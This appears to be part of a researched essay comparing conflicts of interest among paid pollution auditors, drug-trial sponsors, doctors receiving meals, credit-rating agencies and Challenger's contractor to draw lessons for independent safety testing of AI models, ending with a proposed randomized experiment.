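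The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'.

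Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, that gap is about twice the legal limit.

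The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants where the common pool paid their fees. The improvement therefore didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

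Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the new system caused these changes, but it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no random comparison.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of money when nothing has been agreed. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and at that price both sides may well have known what the plant was buying. Duflo and colleagues mention that some plants could have agreed on a report's contents beforehand. The results show what can happen when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, but some of those auditors may have sold their findings.

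### Drug trials and the results that nobody publishes

An explicit deal over the result is less likely in a drug trial, because the researchers usually follow a written plan and many people handle the data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

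The sponsored studies weren't obviously worse science, and they were better at blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so some of the bias may have come in when the researchers wrote up their findings. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

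These comparisons can't show that sponsorship caused the difference, because a company might sponsor trials of its most promising drugs or compare them with weak alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with both problems by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors but had different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

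Across all the drugs in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. This difference is the effect of sponsorship only if the trials were otherwise equally good tests of the drug. Oostrom found that the trials had similar doses, lengths and patients, but no one can rule out differences that the trial reports don't mention.

Most of the gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

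A funder can mislead the public without changing any researcher's judgement. A developer could do the same by commissioning five outside tests of a model and publishing only the two most reassuring reports. Every tester might be honest, and a rule protecting testers from pressure would not prevent this.

### A lunch worth less than $20

Doctors who accept a free lunch from a drug company don't usually promise anything in return, so their position is more like that of a board whose investor mentions a spring release over dinner. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues examined payments and prescriptions in 2013 for nearly 280,000 American doctors, focusing on four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

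Doctors who had accepted a single meal were more likely to prescribe the drug it promoted. Their odds of choosing it over similar drugs were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and 118% higher for an antidepressant. The antidepressant made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so the increase would raise its share to about 1.3%.

DeJong and colleagues say that they found an association, not a cause. Sales representatives may take doctors to lunch because those doctors already like the drug. A later review of 36 studies found more signs of a causal effect, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). Increases in prescribing followed payments, and the link was stronger for larger payments. The timing is better evidence than the size of the payments, since companies may spend most on the doctors they expect to be most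 receptive. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* adds that several studies designed to identify causes strongly suggest that payments affect prescribing.

*Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust* describes reciprocity as one of the main explanations for how gifts may influence doctors. People who receive a gift feel obliged to give something back, and doctors can do so by prescribing the company's drug. But when the gift is a lunch, a sales representative generally talks about the drug during the meal, and the doctor may be persuaded by that. A study would have to separate the effect of the food from the effect of the sales talk to show that the gift itself changed the doctor's judgement.

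The comparison with safety testing is also imperfect because two drugs in the same class are often about equally good, so a doctor can favour one without thinking that any patient will suffer. A tester who believes a model is dangerous can't pass it without thinking that people may be harmed. A small favour is more likely to influence a tester who is unsure, for example, whether an ambiguous result justifies another week of work.

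### Rating agencies and their best clients

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

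The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that bonds had simply become safer. But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, perhaps because their clients shared more confidential information. An AI developer might similarly give better access to a laboratory it had hired than to one it hadn't.

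Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion loan to Disney, for instance, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost the company up to $225,000 a year. A one-step downgrade doesn't always change the rate, so its cost can vary during the same loan.

Agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points a quarter, or 26% of the average. Agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade clients that were likely to be more profitable for them. They showed the same reluctance after commodity prices crashed, when some clients were obviously in trouble.

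Nobody assigned these costs at random, but following the same loan over time rules out the explanation that only unusually sound companies took such loans. Better information doesn't explain the result well either, because clients with more to lose from a downgrade did not go on to perform better. Herpfer and Maturana therefore have a good case that the agencies were protecting their clients. The researchers couldn't observe private conversations, but an agency wouldn't need a secret deal to know that an expensive downgrade might annoy a good client. The pattern also didn't weaken after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over earlier inflated ratings and renewed their commitment to quality.

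Changing who pays doesn't guarantee neutrality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors can lean towards what those investors prefer. A laboratory that depended on donors who feared AI might likewise be too quick to find danger.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers feared cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

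Thiokol's staff asked for a break to talk among themselves. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, although the engineers who had argued against it had not changed their minds. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer". NASA had been considering a second supplier for the boosters, so Thiokol had a commercial reason to keep NASA happy. The commission didn't describe any bribe or explicit threat.

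The sociologist Diane Vaughan, however, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had not knowingly risked lives to protect a contract. Engineers and managers at both organisations had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights and had repeatedly judged the risk acceptable, which she called the "normalization of deviance". The engineers' evidence about temperature was also weak that night, because hot gas had leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. NASA's managers routinely questioned contractors' evidence rigorously, and in Vaughan's view they thought they were following the rules.

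Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site and refused to sign the recommendation, later wrote a memoir that put much more weight on pressure from NASA. He was there, but he also had his own role to defend. A single case can't show what Thiokol would have recommended to a customer who had taken the first answer calmly. Vaughan's account makes a deliberate trade of safety for money unlikely, but it doesn't rule out commercial pressure, which she thought had already shaped what people at both organisations considered normal.

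The case is also a reason to draw only limited conclusions from decisions that nobody opposed, such as the two delays OpenAI's safety committee requested.

### What researchers know about AI

Research on money and judgement in AI is at a much earlier stage. Most studies count financial ties without testing whether those ties change anyone's findings.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Almost 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and more than a third did in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they don't claim that these authors acted on it. They suggest that the field's main conferences should require authors to declare such conflicts, as many journals already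 do.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers were cited more and were more insular in what they cited. Funding may therefore affect which questions researchers pursue, but companies may also fund researchers whose work was already influential. Neither study can show whether a company's money makes researchers more likely to call its models safe.

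Companies also control much of the information that critics would need. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the firms that regulation might affect also generate and hold the data on what their products do. Researchers without access to an unreleased model can't repeat the developer's tests, whereas a researcher who doubts a drug trial can run another one, though at great expense.

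*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on AI policy didn't mention the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers might have judged the article differently had they known, although the five may have held the same views without those jobs.

A similar case is FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems, but some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. In January 2025 Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. The poor disclosure doesn't show that Epoch AI tilted the test in OpenAI's favour.

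No published study seems to compare the safety findings of evaluators paid by developers with those of evaluators paid by someone else. It also seems that no one outside the developers has measured whether developers make less careful safety decisions when a funding round is near.

### From pollution auditors to AI testers

Repeat business is probably the feature of the other fields that applies most directly to AI evaluation. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an evaluator that offends one of them could lose much of its work. Even an evaluator that accepts no fees needs early access to the next model, which the developer can refuse. Paying evaluators from a common pool would therefore solve only part of the problem unless someone other than the developer also guaranteed their access.

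Developers also usually choose their own testers, as Gujarat's plants did. They often choose the tests and decide which results to publish. The pressure may be greater on in-house staff, who depend on the developer for their salary and often own its shares. Developers could easily copy the remedy for unpublished drug trials by publishing a list of planned tests before starting and later accounting for every result.

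Repeating a test is a less complete remedy for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant in the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A second laboratory could rerun a test on an AI model and discover that the first had invented or left out results. But it couldn't directly measure how much the model would help someone planning a biological attack, so two honest laboratories might agree on every score and still disagree about the danger.

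Learning to test a new model takes time, so assigning a different testing laboratory to each release could make the tests worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where getting to know a client is expensive. They also think auditors may protect their reputations more carefully in a market with only a few firms, as AI evaluation is now. But the big rating agencies also had few competitors, and they still rated their best clients leniently.

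Influence is hard to detect with so few developers. In Herpfer and Maturana's data, the average chance of a downgrade was only about 2.6% per quarter, and they needed many loans over many years to see that it fell when a downgrade would cost the client more. A developer may release a dozen important models in that time. If money made its testers 25% less likely to fail a model, the effect would probably not be detectable from the release record alone.

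An experiment could look at individual tests instead of whole releases. Several developers could pay into a shared fund, and an outside body could randomly assign each test to a laboratory the developer had chosen or to one it hadn't. Another team would rerun a random fifth of the tests without knowing who had run them first. After a few years, the outside body could check whether laboratories reported less danger when the developer had chosen them.
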